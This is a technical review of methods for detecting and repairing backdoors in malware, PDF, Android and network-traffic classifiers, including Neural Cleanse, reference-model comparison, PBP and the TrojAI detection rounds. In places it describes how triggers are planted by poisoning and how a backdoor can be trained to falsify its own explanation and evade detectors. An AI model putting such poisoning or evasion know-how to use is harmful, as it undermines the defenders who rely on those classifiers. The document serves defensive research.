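|---|---|---|
| Top 3 (all natural) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Top 10 (3 natural, 7 planted) | −2.6 | 2.3 |
| All 13 | −4.7 | −4.7 |

Copying ten features would miss the all-or-nothing trigger. The analyst can copy larger and larger sets until one makes the classifier label malware as benign, then remove features one by one to see which are necessary. But a large set from an ordinary benign app may have the same effect, so the test also needs to copy the same number of top-ranked features from unsuspected apps as a control. The suspected app's features would suggest a trigger only if their success rate were clearly higher than that of the control features.

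Selective backdoors would often pass this test, because their triggers would usually fail when copied into randomly chosen malware. Using samples from the right family would solve this, but the analyst may not know a file's family when the classifier labels it benign.

### What makes a copy realistic

Mohseni and colleagues' objection to interventional SHAP applies to copying too, since combining features from two files can produce a vector that no real file has. A flipped label might then reflect the model's erratic behavior on impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish three standards that a flow record can meet:

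- It obeys explicit rules. Durations can't be negative, a maximum can't be below the mean, and TCP flags must be zero in a flow that doesn't use TCP.
- It resembles real data, according to some statistical test.
- Real packets could produce it.

Their experiments enforced only rules of the first kind, partly with software that repairs invalid rows. Such repairs could destroy a trigger. For example, one repair step limits a standard deviation to the difference between the maximum and the minimum. If an analyst copied a trigger with a TTL standard deviation of 0.3 into a flow whose minimum and maximum TTL are both 64, this step would reset the standard deviation to zero.

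Copying all the TTL statistics together avoids that, but the copied values may still not fit the new flow, because the trigger's standard deviation depends on the number of packets. Editing the packets and recomputing the record is the most reliable approach, but it requires the original traffic.

Copying features realistically into an Android app means inserting working code. For each feature, Yang and colleagues chose the piece of benign code that changed the fewest other features. An analyst could do the same, but would then have to check whether the copied features or these side effects flipped the label. Inserting other code with similar side effects would provide a comparison.

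Windows files are more restrictive. With Severi and colleagues' tool, an analyst could reliably copy only 17 features into a working program. Testing feature vectors first is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, as long as the analyst treats a positive result as a lead to check on real files.

### Backdoors that change their own explanation

These methods assume that attribution accurately reflects what the model is doing. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls training can make a backdoor change both the prediction and its explanation. On images, the attack hid the trigger from the heat map and made SentiNet much less effective.

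They also tested Android malware, training a neural network on DREBIN features so that malware with the trigger would appear benign and its explanation would point to ten common features of harmless apps. The attack changed the label every time, and the ten top-ranked features overlapped with the chosen false explanation by 99.9% on average. On apps without the trigger, the explanations overlapped with the original model's by 88%, so an analyst who checked ordinary apps might notice little wrong.

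Copying the top-ranked features would fail against this backdoor, because the list contains decoys instead of the trigger. However, the attacker must control the training process, which requires much more access than submitting poisoned files. In the image tests, fooling one explanation method usually didn't fool the others, so Noppel and colleagues suggest comparing several. An attacker could still try to train against all of them at once. Removing features from a suspicious app and checking whether the prediction changes doesn't rely on gradients and might still expose the trigger.

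## Trigger reconstruction tested on apps, tables and flow records

Trigger reconstruction doesn't require inputs that contain the trigger, but there is little evidence that it works on security classifiers. Most of the tests come from papers that propose a new attack and run Neural Cleanse as one of several defenses. Researchers who propose an attack have little reason to tune a defense until it works, so their negative results are fairly weak evidence against it.

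### Neural Cleanse on an Android classifier

Yang and colleagues ran the add-only version of Neural Cleanse described earlier on Android classifiers with Jigsaw Puzzle backdoors, which protect only one malware family. After consulting the Neural Cleanse team, they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave the size penalty a small weight from the start.

The outlier test can't work with two labels, so they compared the sizes of the patterns found in backdoored and clean models:

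| Protected family | To force "benign": clean model | To force "benign": backdoored model | To force "malware": clean model | To force "malware": backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 21 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Leadbolt | 21 | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Tencentprotect | 21 | 22 | 7 | 8 |

Every pattern forced its label more than 99% of the time. The backdoored Mobisec model needed seven more features than its clean counterpart, and the other two backdoored models differed from theirs by one. If the backdoor had made "benign" easier to force, all three should have needed clearly fewer features than the clean models.

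Comparing the two labels within a model doesn't help either. Forcing "malware" took far fewer features than forcing "benign" in all six models, so a defender who suspected the label with the smaller pattern would have chosen "malware" every time. That choice would always have been wrong, because three of the models had no backdoor and the attacker's label in the other three was "benign".

Yang and colleagues give only one size for each search, so it is hard to judge whether a difference of seven features is unusual. They also don't report which features the patterns contained. A pattern of ordinary size could still include several planted features, so the test is better evidence about whether pattern size exposes a backdoor than about whether the search can locate a trigger.

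### Natural triggers or selectivity

One of two plausible reasons for this failure is that the search found natural triggers. Yang and colleagues suspect that clean models already contain feature combinations that get malware past them, and their results support this, since adding 21 features was enough in a clean model. Their planted triggers for these families had 20, 18 and 23 features, so even if those triggers had worked on all malware, they would barely have reduced the size of the smallest successful pattern. The problem also occurs with images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found highly successful triggers for every class on two standard image datasets, including classes without a backdoor.

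The other possible reason is that the backdoors were selective. The planted triggers worked on only 9% to 50% of malware outside the protected families, but the search required 99%.

Searching one family at a time would only partly fix this. The most successful of the paper's ten Android triggers worked on 97.9% of its own family, still below the required 99%. Lowering the requirement to 90% would let six of the ten pass, along with a larger number of natural triggers.

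Testing Neural Cleanse on a universal backdoor could help separate the two explanations. Yang and colleagues tested MNTD and STRIP on their universal backdoor, whose trigger had 10 to 20 features, and STRIP had an AUC of 0.80. They give no Neural Cleanse result for it.

That result would have been informative if the trigger had 10 features. If a 10-feature trigger works on nearly all malware, the smallest forcing pattern has at most 10 features, well below the 21 needed in a clean model. If Neural Cleanse had found a pattern that small, it probably failed on Jigsaw Puzzle because of selectivity. A 20-feature trigger would have been much less informative, because it is almost as large as the natural patterns.

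The closest substitute is the test by Tian and colleagues described earlier, in which Neural Cleanse completely missed two universal triggers. This shows that the search can fail even when a trigger isn't selective. Neural Cleanse did better after the researchers made the data less sparse, which suggests that the data's structure was part of the problem.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tested triggers on clean models. A universal trigger built with Severi and colleagues' method got up to 90% of malware past a clean EMBER network, but a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger for one Android family had almost no effect on a clean network. The universal trigger was therefore largely natural, and even a search that recovered it perfectly from a poisoned model might return much the same features from a clean one. The Jigsaw Puzzle trigger would be much better evidence of poisoning if a search could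 find it.

Both causes probably contributed to the Jigsaw Puzzle result. The search could easily find natural triggers, and the planted trigger was too selective to meet the search's criteria. The existing tests don't show which mattered more.

### Trying every value in a table

Tables of loans or land measurements are an imperfect substitute for security data. They mix numbers with categories, as flow records do, but their rows don't have to correspond to a working program or connection.

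Pleiter and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a brute-force search over one feature at a time. They tried each feature's possible values, including some slightly outside the normal range. For each value, they changed that feature in every row of the test set and recorded how often the model predicted each class, much like a partial dependence plot. If the trigger is a single value of a single feature, setting that value should make the model assign nearly every row to the target class.

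One of the datasets contains seven types of forest cover, with features such as elevation and slope. When elevation was the trigger feature, the backdoored model consistently predicted the target class, class 4, at high values. But the clean model also consistently predicted a single class, class 6, at high values. The backdoored model also put every row in class 5 when elevation was near 500, although the attacker had not targeted that class. An analyst would see several apparent triggers and couldn't tell from the plots which one was planted.

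When the attacker used slope, a less important feature, the false triggers disappeared and the search could identify the real one. Severi and colleagues deliberately built their malware triggers from features with a large influence on the model, so those triggers are likely to be hidden among natural ones and harder to identify.

The method also struggled with two-feature triggers, since changing one of the features didn't always activate the backdoor. Searching pairs would be much slower. The loan dataset has 68 features. If each had 100 values to try, there would be 6,800 single changes but

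(68 × 67 / 2) × 100 × 100 ≈ 22.8 million

paired changes, each of which requires running the model on the test set.

Pleiter and colleagues present typical examples but don't count how often the search succeeded. They conclude that this kind of defense is hard to adapt to tables, because one important feature can change the output as strongly as a trigger does. They expect it to do somewhat better when a model's features are about equally important.

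### Anomaly scores that could not reach the threshold

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested Neural Cleanse on a different type of trigger. The paper's attack converts categories to numbers based on how common they are, then computes one shift for each feature. It adds the same shifts to every poisoned row and clips the results to each feature's normal range.

The attack adds to the original values, so triggered rows can still differ from each other. A shift of 5 turns 10 into 15 and 30 into 35. The usual Neural Cleanse formula, with a mask value of 1, would write the same number into both rows. It describes this kind of trigger poorly, except for features where the shift pushes most rows to the same limit.

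Tajalli and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to tables and tested it on 15 backdoored and 15 clean models, covering three types of neural network and five datasets. All 30 anomaly scores were below the threshold of 2, which they call a complete failure of the method.

Four of the five datasets have only two classes, so the anomaly index should be about 0.67 regardless of the sizes of the reconstructed patterns. Of the 24 scores on these datasets, 23 were between 0.66 and 0.69, and the other was 0.37. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that Neural Cleanse would have failed to flag these models even if it had reconstructed every trigger perfectly.

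Only the forest dataset, which has seven classes, could have produced a meaningful score:

| Neural network | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| SAINT | 1.52 | 0.67 |
| TabNet | 0.005 | 1.91 |

A clean model has the highest score. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch one of the three backdoored models and wrongly flag one of the three clean ones. This is evidence against the method, but it comes from three pairs of models and one target label, though Tajalli and colleagues say that other labels gave similar results. The paper doesn't compare the reconstructed features with those the attack changed, so it's unclear whether the search found any part of the trigger.

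### Searching flow records one feature at a time

Spelter and colleagues designed a trigger search specifically for network traffic. They say Neural Cleanse is ineffective when applied directly to traffic classifiers, but they don't give figures. They also worried that searching over all features at once would be unstable, because flow features have very different scales and meanings, so their method changes one feature at a time.

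They trained a neural network on a public dataset of normal and attack traffic with more than 80 flow features, and poisoned a tiny share of the training data. In one set of tests on password-guessing attacks, the backdoor succeeded 79% of the time with 0.002% of the data poisoned, and 100% of the time with 0.005%.

The search tries to make attack flows look benign by changing a feature in one of three ways:

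- *Shift* adds the same amount δ to the feature's value in every flow.
- *Override* replaces the value with δ.
- *Sampling* replaces the value with one taken from benign flows.

The defender doesn't know how the attacker built the trigger, so it makes sense to try several kinds of change. For example, an override suits a fixed trigger value, while a shift suits a trigger like CatBack's. The defender searches for the smallest δ that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold, such as 80% of attack flows.

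In one test, the researchers poisoned the number of packets per second in the backward direction, which is the direction of replies to whoever opened the connection. The raw search ranked features by the size of the change they needed:

| Rank | Feature | Smallest change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard deviation of forward gaps | 0.48 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Minimum gap | 0.59 | 80.6% |
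| 3 | Average gap | 0.80 | 80.5% |
| 4 | Standard deviation of gaps | 0.93 | 82.4% |
| 21 | Backward packets per second (poisoned) | 4.00 | 98.7% |

The poisoned feature needed a large change, perhaps because the attacker's value was far from ordinary ones, so it ranked low. A trigger that involves very few features can still require a large change, so ranking by the size of the change favors features the model is naturally sensitive to.

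The poisoned feature had the highest success rate of the five. But the search can stop as soon as the success rate passes the threshold, so the other four might also have reached higher rates with larger changes. Spelter and colleagues conclude that neither a small change nor a high success rate is enough to identify a poisoned feature.

### Comparing the results with a reference model

Their solution is to run the same search on a reference model and look for features that behave differently. For each feature, they calculate two differences:

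- D is the difference between the smallest changes the two models need.
- A is the difference between the highest success rates the search reaches in the two models.

Both ignore direction, so they are never negative. The researchers divide every D by the largest D among all features, and every A by the largest A. This gives two numbers between 0 and 1, d and a, which they combine into a score:

(d + a + √(d² + a²)) / 3

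In one test, the poisoned feature was flow duration, which clearly ranked first. Its D of 5.80 was the largest of any feature, so d = 1. Its A was 0.1625 and the largest A was 0.185, so a = 0.878. Its score was (1 + 0.878 + 1.331)/3 = 1.07. The runner-up, "Active Min", had D = 0 and A = 0.185, for a score of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

The comparison also moved backward packets per second from 21st place to first, with a score of 0.986. It was less successful when the researchers poisoned the total time between backward packets. That feature scored 0.889 and came second to backward packets per second, which was unpoisoned in that model and scored 0.914. The paper says the poisoned feature consistently scored significantly higher than the others, but its table contradicts this.

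Ranking the trigger feature first in two tests and second in the third is still a good result with more than 80 candidates. An analyst who checked the top two features would have found it each time. But these are only three tests, all on one dataset and one type of model.

The score doesn't show whether a model is backdoored. Some feature always has the largest D, so its d is 1 and its score is at least (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, even if both models are clean, as long as the D values aren't all zero. A defender would need to know what scores clean models usually get, but Spelter and colleagues report no test with a clean suspect model and set no threshold. Their results therefore apply to identifying the trigger's features once the defender already believes there is a trigger.

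Ignoring the signs of the two differences may also produce false positives. A backdoor should make a feature easier to exploit, by reducing the change needed or raising the success rate, but a feature that has become harder to exploit can get the same score. Keeping the signs would be a simple improvement to test.

### Linked features and two-feature triggers

These experiments changed individual numbers in a flow record. An attacker who sends real traffic can't change one number alone, because delaying a packet changes several linked features.

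A model poisoned with such traffic might learn to respond to the group of changes as a whole, so altering one number at a time could have little effect. It might instead learn to respond to several of the linked features separately. The search could then return a group of related features, which would be a useful clue. A test with edited packets would show which happens.

Spelter and colleagues also planted triggers that used two features. One pair was flow duration and the total time between forward packets. With 0.002% of the data poisoned, this backdoor had an 80% success rate on password-guessing attacks. At 0.005%, it reached 100% on two other attack types. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

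The other pair was forward packets per second and total packets per second. Each was a relatively weak trigger alone, but together they succeeded nearly every time, even at the lowest poisoning rates tested.

For both pairs, the paper reports only attack success and clean accuracy, with no feature ranking or other measure of whether the search found the pair. The researchers acknowledge that a trigger spread over several features may weaken the signal from each one. If a backdoor works only when both values are present, the comparison with a reference model may have nothing to detect.

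### Where a reference model comes from

Spelter and colleagues make their reference model by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The reference model has the same design as the suspect one and learns normal behavior from a small set of data that the defender trusts. The method depends on that data being trustworthy, because comparing the two models would not reveal a backdoor that both had learned.

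At very low poisoning rates, even a random sample has a fair chance of being clean. If an attacker has poisoned 0.001% of the flows, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no poisoned flows. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance falls to about 37%. A smaller sample is more likely to be clean and is easier to check by hand. But a model trained on little data will differ from the suspect model even if neither is poisoned, and the score doesn't separate those differences from the effects of poisoning.

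A defender with plenty of trusted data can more simply train a new classifier to replace the suspect one. Comparing the suspect classifier with a reference model makes more sense when the trusted data is too limited for that, or when the defender wants to learn what the attacker did.

Yang and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones, but the pattern sizes didn't distinguish them because the search covered malware in general, where a selective backdoor changes little. Comparing the two models one malware family at a time would be a better test, although testing 400 families would create many chances for false alarms. Pleiter and colleagues also compared backdoored models with clean ones, and found it hard to tell them apart without knowing the target label.

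Finding the trigger can make repair much easier. Spelter and colleagues cite their own 2025 paper, *Quantifying the Impact of Poisoning Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Attack Classification*, on classifiers that read individual packets. In that study, repairs restored up to 99% of performance on poisoned inputs once the defender had correctly identified the trigger.

The method in the newer study compared the network's responses to inputs with and without the trigger, switched off the neurons whose responses differed most, and retrained the network on clean data. When 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%. But when only 0.005% was poisoned, 26% of attacks still succeeded.

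### Repairing or flagging a model without finding the trigger

Some defenses for malware classifiers don't reconstruct the trigger. PBP, Nguyen and colleagues' method, is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. It requires a small set of clean, correctly labeled files and works in two stages.

PBP first looks for neurons that may support the backdoor. Some layers of the suspect network recorded the average and spread of their inputs during training, including inputs from the poisoned samples. PBP trains a new network on the clean files while making its layers match those statistics. It then marks the neurons that this training pushes hardest to change.

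In the second stage, PBP adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and retrains it on the clean files. At regular intervals, it updates the marked neurons in the opposite direction from normal training, which is meant to make the network unlearn the backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it with 0.5% to 5% of the training data poisoned:

| Backdoor | Success rate before | Success rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
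|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, EMBER | 99% | 15–18% | 99% | 96–97% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Android | 83–100% | 1–13% | 99% | 97% |

Five other retraining methods left the EMBER backdoor with a success rate above 99%. Some of them removed the Android backdoor, but only at certain poisoning rates. In the main tests, the clean set was a tenth the size of the training data. PBP also worked against Jigsaw Puzzle when the clean set was only 1% the size of the training data, or just under 1,000 apps.

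On EMBER, the repaired network resisted the trigger much better than a network nobody had poisoned. The trigger fooled the repaired network 15–18% of the time and the clean network up to 90% of the time. PBP achieved this partly by making the network more likely to call files malware. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to benign files that the repaired network misclassified. Half of the EMBER test files are benign, so a drop in accuracy of about 2.4 percentage points means that roughly 5% of benign files became false alarms, which would be a serious problem for an antivirus product.

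Further training on the clean files recovered some of the lost accuracy on the Android data. At the lowest poisoning rate, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.2%, while the backdoor's success rate rose only from 4% to 6%. That poisoning rate was still five times the 0.1% that Yang and colleagues used in their main experiments, so PBP's effect on a more lightly poisoned model remains uncertain.

PBP doesn't determine whether the original model was backdoored or identify which features activated the backdoor. A company that used it couldn't search its archives for malware that had already evaded detection, or trace the poisoned files to whoever submitted them. It also couldn't directly check that the repair had worked.

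This last problem also affects other repair methods. Pleiter and colleagues switched off about half of the output neurons in certain layers of a network and retrained it, which cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%. But they point out that a real defender can't see the success rate, so they don't know when to stop removing neurons. Tajalli and colleagues used a similar method on ten networks with CatBack backdoors, and the success rate afterward ranged from 0.15% to 99.96%. A correctly reconstructed trigger would let the defender measure the success rate after a repair.

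MNTD learns from examples to recognize backdoored models, but it doesn't reconstruct the trigger. It had an AUC of 0.92 when Yang and colleagues tested it on decision-tree models with the backdoor that Severi and colleagues had designed to be hardest to detect. That test required training 4,608 practice models, and the defender knew which 35 features an attacker could modify. Against Jigsaw Puzzle, MNTD's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52, about the same as guessing, even when Yang and colleagues gave it the exact list of 2,171 features that the attacker could insert into working apps.

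Defenders who have the training set can look for poisoned samples instead. Besides isolation forest and clustering, Utomo and colleagues mention Spectral Signatures, a filter that looks for samples that produce unusual activity inside the network. In Pleiter and colleagues' tests on tables, this filter separated poisoned rows from clean ones in most cases, but it mostly failed when the attacker set the trigger features to the values most common in the target class. When a filter isolates the poisoned samples, an analyst can look for the trigger in the values those samples share, without searching the model for it.

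## Blind tests on many models: the TrojAI security rounds

Most of the tests described so far used few models, and the researchers knew which ones had backdoors. The TrojAI program ran larger tests in which the detectors' developers didn't know which models had them. Its organizers trained 19,264 models for rounds dated from June 2020 to December 2024, and put backdoors in about half of them. Reese and colleagues list 2,568 of these as security models, across six rounds.

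### How the tests worked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. It divided the models in each detection round into three sets. The training set was public and labeled, so teams could use it to build their detectors. The test set stayed on NIST's servers, and teams could try a detector on it about every 12 hours. Through repeated attempts, a team could tune its detector to the test set, so NIST kept a third set, the holdout set, to check for this.

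Teams submitted software, which NIST ran on a machine with no network access. For each model, the software returned the probability that the model had a backdoor. The organizers did not send the test models to the teams, because people could then have examined suspicious models by hand.

NIST's *Results*, a guide to the public leaderboard, says the main table displayed each team's best submission. The best score out of many attempts is likely to overstate a detector's performance somewhat. The guide also warns that a score applies only to that test's dataset and doesn't measure a detector's general quality.

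Besides AUC, the program reported cross-entropy, where lower scores are better. A detector that answers 0.5 for every model gets about 0.69.

### The six security rounds

| Round | What the classifiers read | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF, December 2022 | 135 statistics of a PDF file | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Android, November 2023 | yes/no features of an app | 120 | 120 | 120 |
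| Botnet, February 2024 | first 784 bytes of a network session | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Botnet, March 2024 | the same, with randomized addresses | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| Packer, August 2024 | raw bytes of Windows malware | 120 | 462 | 462 |
| Git, December 2024 | not described | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The PDF classifiers separated malicious documents from harmless ones using features such as the number of pages and JavaScript objects. They were small neural networks with two to seven layers. The Android classifiers were also simple networks. They were trained on a reduced set of DREBIN features and reached 99% accuracy.

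The botnet classifiers were built to detect command-and-control traffic, the messages that infected computers exchange with their operator. The organizers treated each byte as a gray pixel and arranged the 784 bytes in a 28×28 image so that they could use ResNet, a type of network designed for photographs. The image differs from a photograph because vertically adjacent pixels are 28 bytes apart in the session, so a compact square in the image corresponds to several separate pieces of traffic. For the March version, the organizers randomized the network addresses in each packet to keep the classifiers from memorizing them.

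A packer is a tool that compresses or disguises a program. The packer classifiers were MalConv models that read whole files to identify which packer a malware author had used.

### Choosing triggers that real files could contain

For the PDF, Android and botnet rounds, the organizers used SHAP to find influential features and planted the triggers by clean-label poisoning, much as Severi and colleagues had done. The PDF triggers had 3 to 30 features, set to the most common or least common values in the dataset. The 135 features can form about 401,000 different sets of three and about 10³⁰ sets of 30.

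The organizers restricted the triggers differently in each round. For PDFs, they kept only altered samples that passed the validity check described earlier. The Android triggers used only permissions and hardware requirements, which an attacker can add by editing the app's manifest. The botnet triggers could change only packet contents, which left the headers valid. For the packer round, the organizers inserted a new section into the Windows files themselves, which made the models more likely to classify the files as packed with UPX, a common packer.

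These rules exclude many impossible triggers, but they don't guarantee that the malware still works. Changing the contents of a packet could garble the botnet's commands even if the header is valid. Reese and colleagues don't report running any of the altered malware.

### Where the Android and botnet scores came from

The final report's chapter on trigger inversion (another name for trigger reconstruction) ends with a table of scores from 17 rounds. The table includes two security rounds, in which the research institute SRI International achieved AUCs of 0.99 (Android) and 0.71 (the February botnet round).

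If half of the 120 Android test models had backdoors, they form 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. SRI's detector ranked only about 36 of those pairs in the wrong order. The same calculation for the 48 botnet models gives about 167 wrong pairs out of 576. The botnet detector's cross-entropy was 0.65, barely better than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

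Neither the table nor the chapter names the method behind either score, so the Android score, though strong, may not come from trigger reconstruction. SRI's part of the chapter covers several kinds of detector. TopoTrigger reconstructs triggers in images, and another method does so for models that combine images with text. Other SRI detectors look for signs of a backdoor, such as unusual groups of neurons that become active together, without reconstructing a trigger.

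One of these detectors uses attribution. SRI built it for software agents that learn by trial and error, including agents that had to cross a simulated room without stepping in lava. It works in three steps:

1. It gives the agent a set of ordinary situations that don't contain the trigger.
2. For each situation, it calculates how much a slight change in each input would change the agent's preferred action and its estimate of how well things are going. The full table of these derivatives is called a Jacobian.
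3. A second neural network, trained on agents labeled clean or backdoored, reads the Jacobians and predicts whether the agent has a backdoor.

In one example, a clean agent's attributions included negative values that discouraged it from entering the lava, but a backdoored agent's did not. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 in one lava round and 0.98 in another that it hadn't been tuned for. Reese and colleagues state that it doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger. But the trigger-inversion table lists an AUC of 1.00 for SRI in both lava rounds, and this detector is the only one in the chapter for such agents. The table therefore probably also includes scores from methods that don't reconstruct triggers.

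This evidence doesn't show that reconstruction produced the Android and botnet scores. SRI may have used Jacobians for malware classifiers too, since a classifier's score has a derivative for every input feature. A detector might learn the typical derivatives of backdoored models without searching for a pattern that forces the label "benign".

### The organizers' Android baseline

While designing the Android round, the organizers tried existing detectors to see how hard the task would be. The best, a "gradient classifier", had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against triggers made with Combined Greedy. This method corresponds to the blended triggers of Severi and colleagues, which use values that occur together in real harmless files.

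An overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each trigger type, weighted by the number of backdoored models with that type. If there were three equally common types, the baseline's average AUC on the two non-blended types would have been (3 × 0.87 − 0.62)/2 = 0.995, so the blended triggers would account for nearly all of its errors.

The report doesn't break down SRI's 0.99 by trigger type, but the same arithmetic gives a minimum for its detector's AUC on blended triggers. If a third of the backdoored test models had them, the detector's AUC on those models was at least 0.97, because anything lower would have pulled the overall AUC below 0.99 even with perfect scores on the rest. If only a tenth had them, it could have been as low as 0.90. Either would be much higher than the baseline's 0.62, though the organizers may have tested the baseline on different models.

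### Detecting backdoors from the weights alone

Weight analysis is a useful comparison because it can detect backdoors without searching for a trigger. A team from the research institute ICSI calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the minimum, average and spread, and measures of the weight matrices' structure. It then trained an ordinary classifier on the labeled example models to predict from these numbers whether a model had a backdoor.

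ICSI's results are listed under "Malware Detection" I, II and III, which were rounds 12, 17 and 18. The page for the PDF models in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) confirms that they were round 12. The rounds are in date order, so the other two are almost certainly Android and botnet traffic, although the report doesn't specify which botnet version.

| Round | Team | Method | AUC | Cross-entropy |
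|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | ICSI | Weight statistics | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| PDF | SRI | Histograms of weights and eigenvalues | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| PDF | SRI | Neural network that reads the raw weights | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| PDF | SRI | Weight gradients on triggered inputs | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Android | ICSI | Weight statistics | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Android | SRI | Not named | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Android | Organizers | Gradient classifier | 0.87 | not given |
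| Botnet | ICSI | Weight statistics | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Botnet | SRI | Not named | 0.71 | 0.65 |

ICSI's weight statistics did as well as SRI's unnamed methods on both Android and botnet traffic. So even if SRI reconstructed triggers, the Android score doesn't show that reconstruction was necessary. ICSI's method was also fast. It took 719 seconds for the whole Android round, or about 6 seconds per model if that covered the 120 test models.

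The difference between AUCs of 0.71 and 0.72 on botnet traffic is meaningless. With only 24 clean and 24 backdoored models, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.71 at roughly 0.56 to 0.86. ICSI's cross-entropy of 0.97 is worse than answering 0.5 every time would give, so some of its wrong answers were very confident.

SRI's PDF results show how much the choice of statistics matters. An attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network does, so SRI designed detectors that ignore this order. The detectors also ignored the order of the layers, which SRI's researchers think may have been a mistake. The most successful version was based on how the weights would need to change in response to inputs with a trigger. Reese and colleagues don't explain where these inputs came from. The inputs may have been guesses at the trigger, since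 Reese and colleagues mention in discussing a harder round that such inputs may not activate any backdoor.

Weight analysis may have worked well on the PDF and Android classifiers because those models were small. Reese and colleagues argue that learning a backdoor has to change individual weights a lot in a small network, while in a large one the change can be spread over many weights. Dividing each dataset's size by its number of models gives about 0.2 megabytes per PDF model, 8 per Android model and 61 per February botnet model. But the February botnet round also had fewer training models, 48 instead of 120, so it's unclear how much of the drop in AUC came from model size.

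The March botnet round had eight times as many training models and the same network designs. Comparing scores from the two botnet rounds could have helped separate these explanations, but the report doesn't include that comparison.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, used a form of weight analysis that can work without labeled examples. A backdoor that works on every input tends to increase the network's last-layer weights for the target label. The team added up these weights for each label and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the full range of values. With only two labels, the gap equals the range and the result is always 1, so the test can't help with a classifier that has one output for "malicious" and one for "benign". It could be tried on the packer models.

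### What the labeled examples gave the detectors

Many TrojAI detectors depended heavily on the labeled training models. A method that reconstructs triggers can use these models to choose a threshold when there are only two labels. Suppose the smallest pattern that forces "benign" has 18 to 25 features in clean models and 12 to 17 in backdoored ones. A defender with one suspect model and a 16-feature pattern can't tell whether 16 is unusually small, but a defender who also has 60 labeled models of each kind can.

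Teams could also learn from the examples what the organizers' backdoors looked like. The hidden models in a round came from the same dataset, network designs and trigger-selection methods as the training models. A real defender can train practice models but has to guess what the attacker did. Real backdoors are probably also much rarer than in these tests. A detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would look excellent in a test with 60 backdoored and 60 clean models. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms for every backdoor it caught.

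Even for TopoTrigger, a detector that reconstructs triggers, accuracy on image classifiers rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models.

Evidence is mixed on how well such detectors transfer to other attacks. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that uses a network's weights as the features in a logistic regression. On small image classifiers, a version that first sorted the weights by size had an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 when the training and test models had different triggers.

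Detectors built for one TrojAI image round generally did worse when the organizers ran them on two others. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors gradually began to work on several rounds. In the last of the three rounds, detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. They did about equally well on the test and holdout sets, so teams didn't seem to have gained much from repeated attempts. These checks covered only image classifiers, so the amount of overfitting in the security rounds is uncertain.

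### Rounds missing from the table

The PDF, March botnet, packer and Git rounds don't appear in the trigger-inversion table. Reese and colleagues describe the table as covering rounds where these methods achieved acceptable results, so a round could be missing because the results were poor, because nobody tried the methods on it, or because the authors reported the work elsewhere.

In the PDF round, for example, SRI's AUC of 0.91 with triggered inputs appears in the chapter on weight analysis. It is higher than several scores in the trigger-inversion table, which go as low as 0.61.

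The packer round may have been a mitigation contest rather than a detection contest. Its training-set page in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the models as data for removing the effects of triggers. However, the round had a holdout set, which the program's two named mitigation rounds did not.

The table can't establish a success rate for reconstruction either, because it may leave out failures.

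### The program's view of trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as models grew larger. Most of the evidence comes from image and text models. The group says weight analysis works best on smaller models when examples are available for comparison, conditions that fit the PDF and Android rounds well.

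They also list several limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning. It can also struggle if several triggers lead to the same label or if the trigger looks like ordinary data. The last problem applies to the blended malware triggers described earlier. The authors add that techniques that work for one kind of AI often fail for another, and that teams had to do significant work adapting their methods.

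### Why a correct verdict may not identify the trigger

A TrojAI detector returned only a probability, so its score didn't depend on whether it had found the trigger. A detector that recovered every trigger feature could get the same AUC as one that only detected an unusual average in the third layer.

Some of the steps that help detect a backdoor also discard the information needed to identify its trigger. In the earlier linear example, poisoning changed the weights of ten planted features from −0.1 to −0.7. A histogram of the weights would show ten more values near −0.7, which might be enough to classify the model as backdoored, but it wouldn't show which features they belonged to. Sorting the weights has the same drawback because it removes each weight's position. In one test on networks that classify handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC of the logistic regression from 0.54 to 0.87.

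A team from Perspecta and Indiana University worked on both weight analysis and trigger inversion. The team acknowledges that weight analysis gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, with no direct evidence such as the trigger itself. It suggests screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then confirming the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

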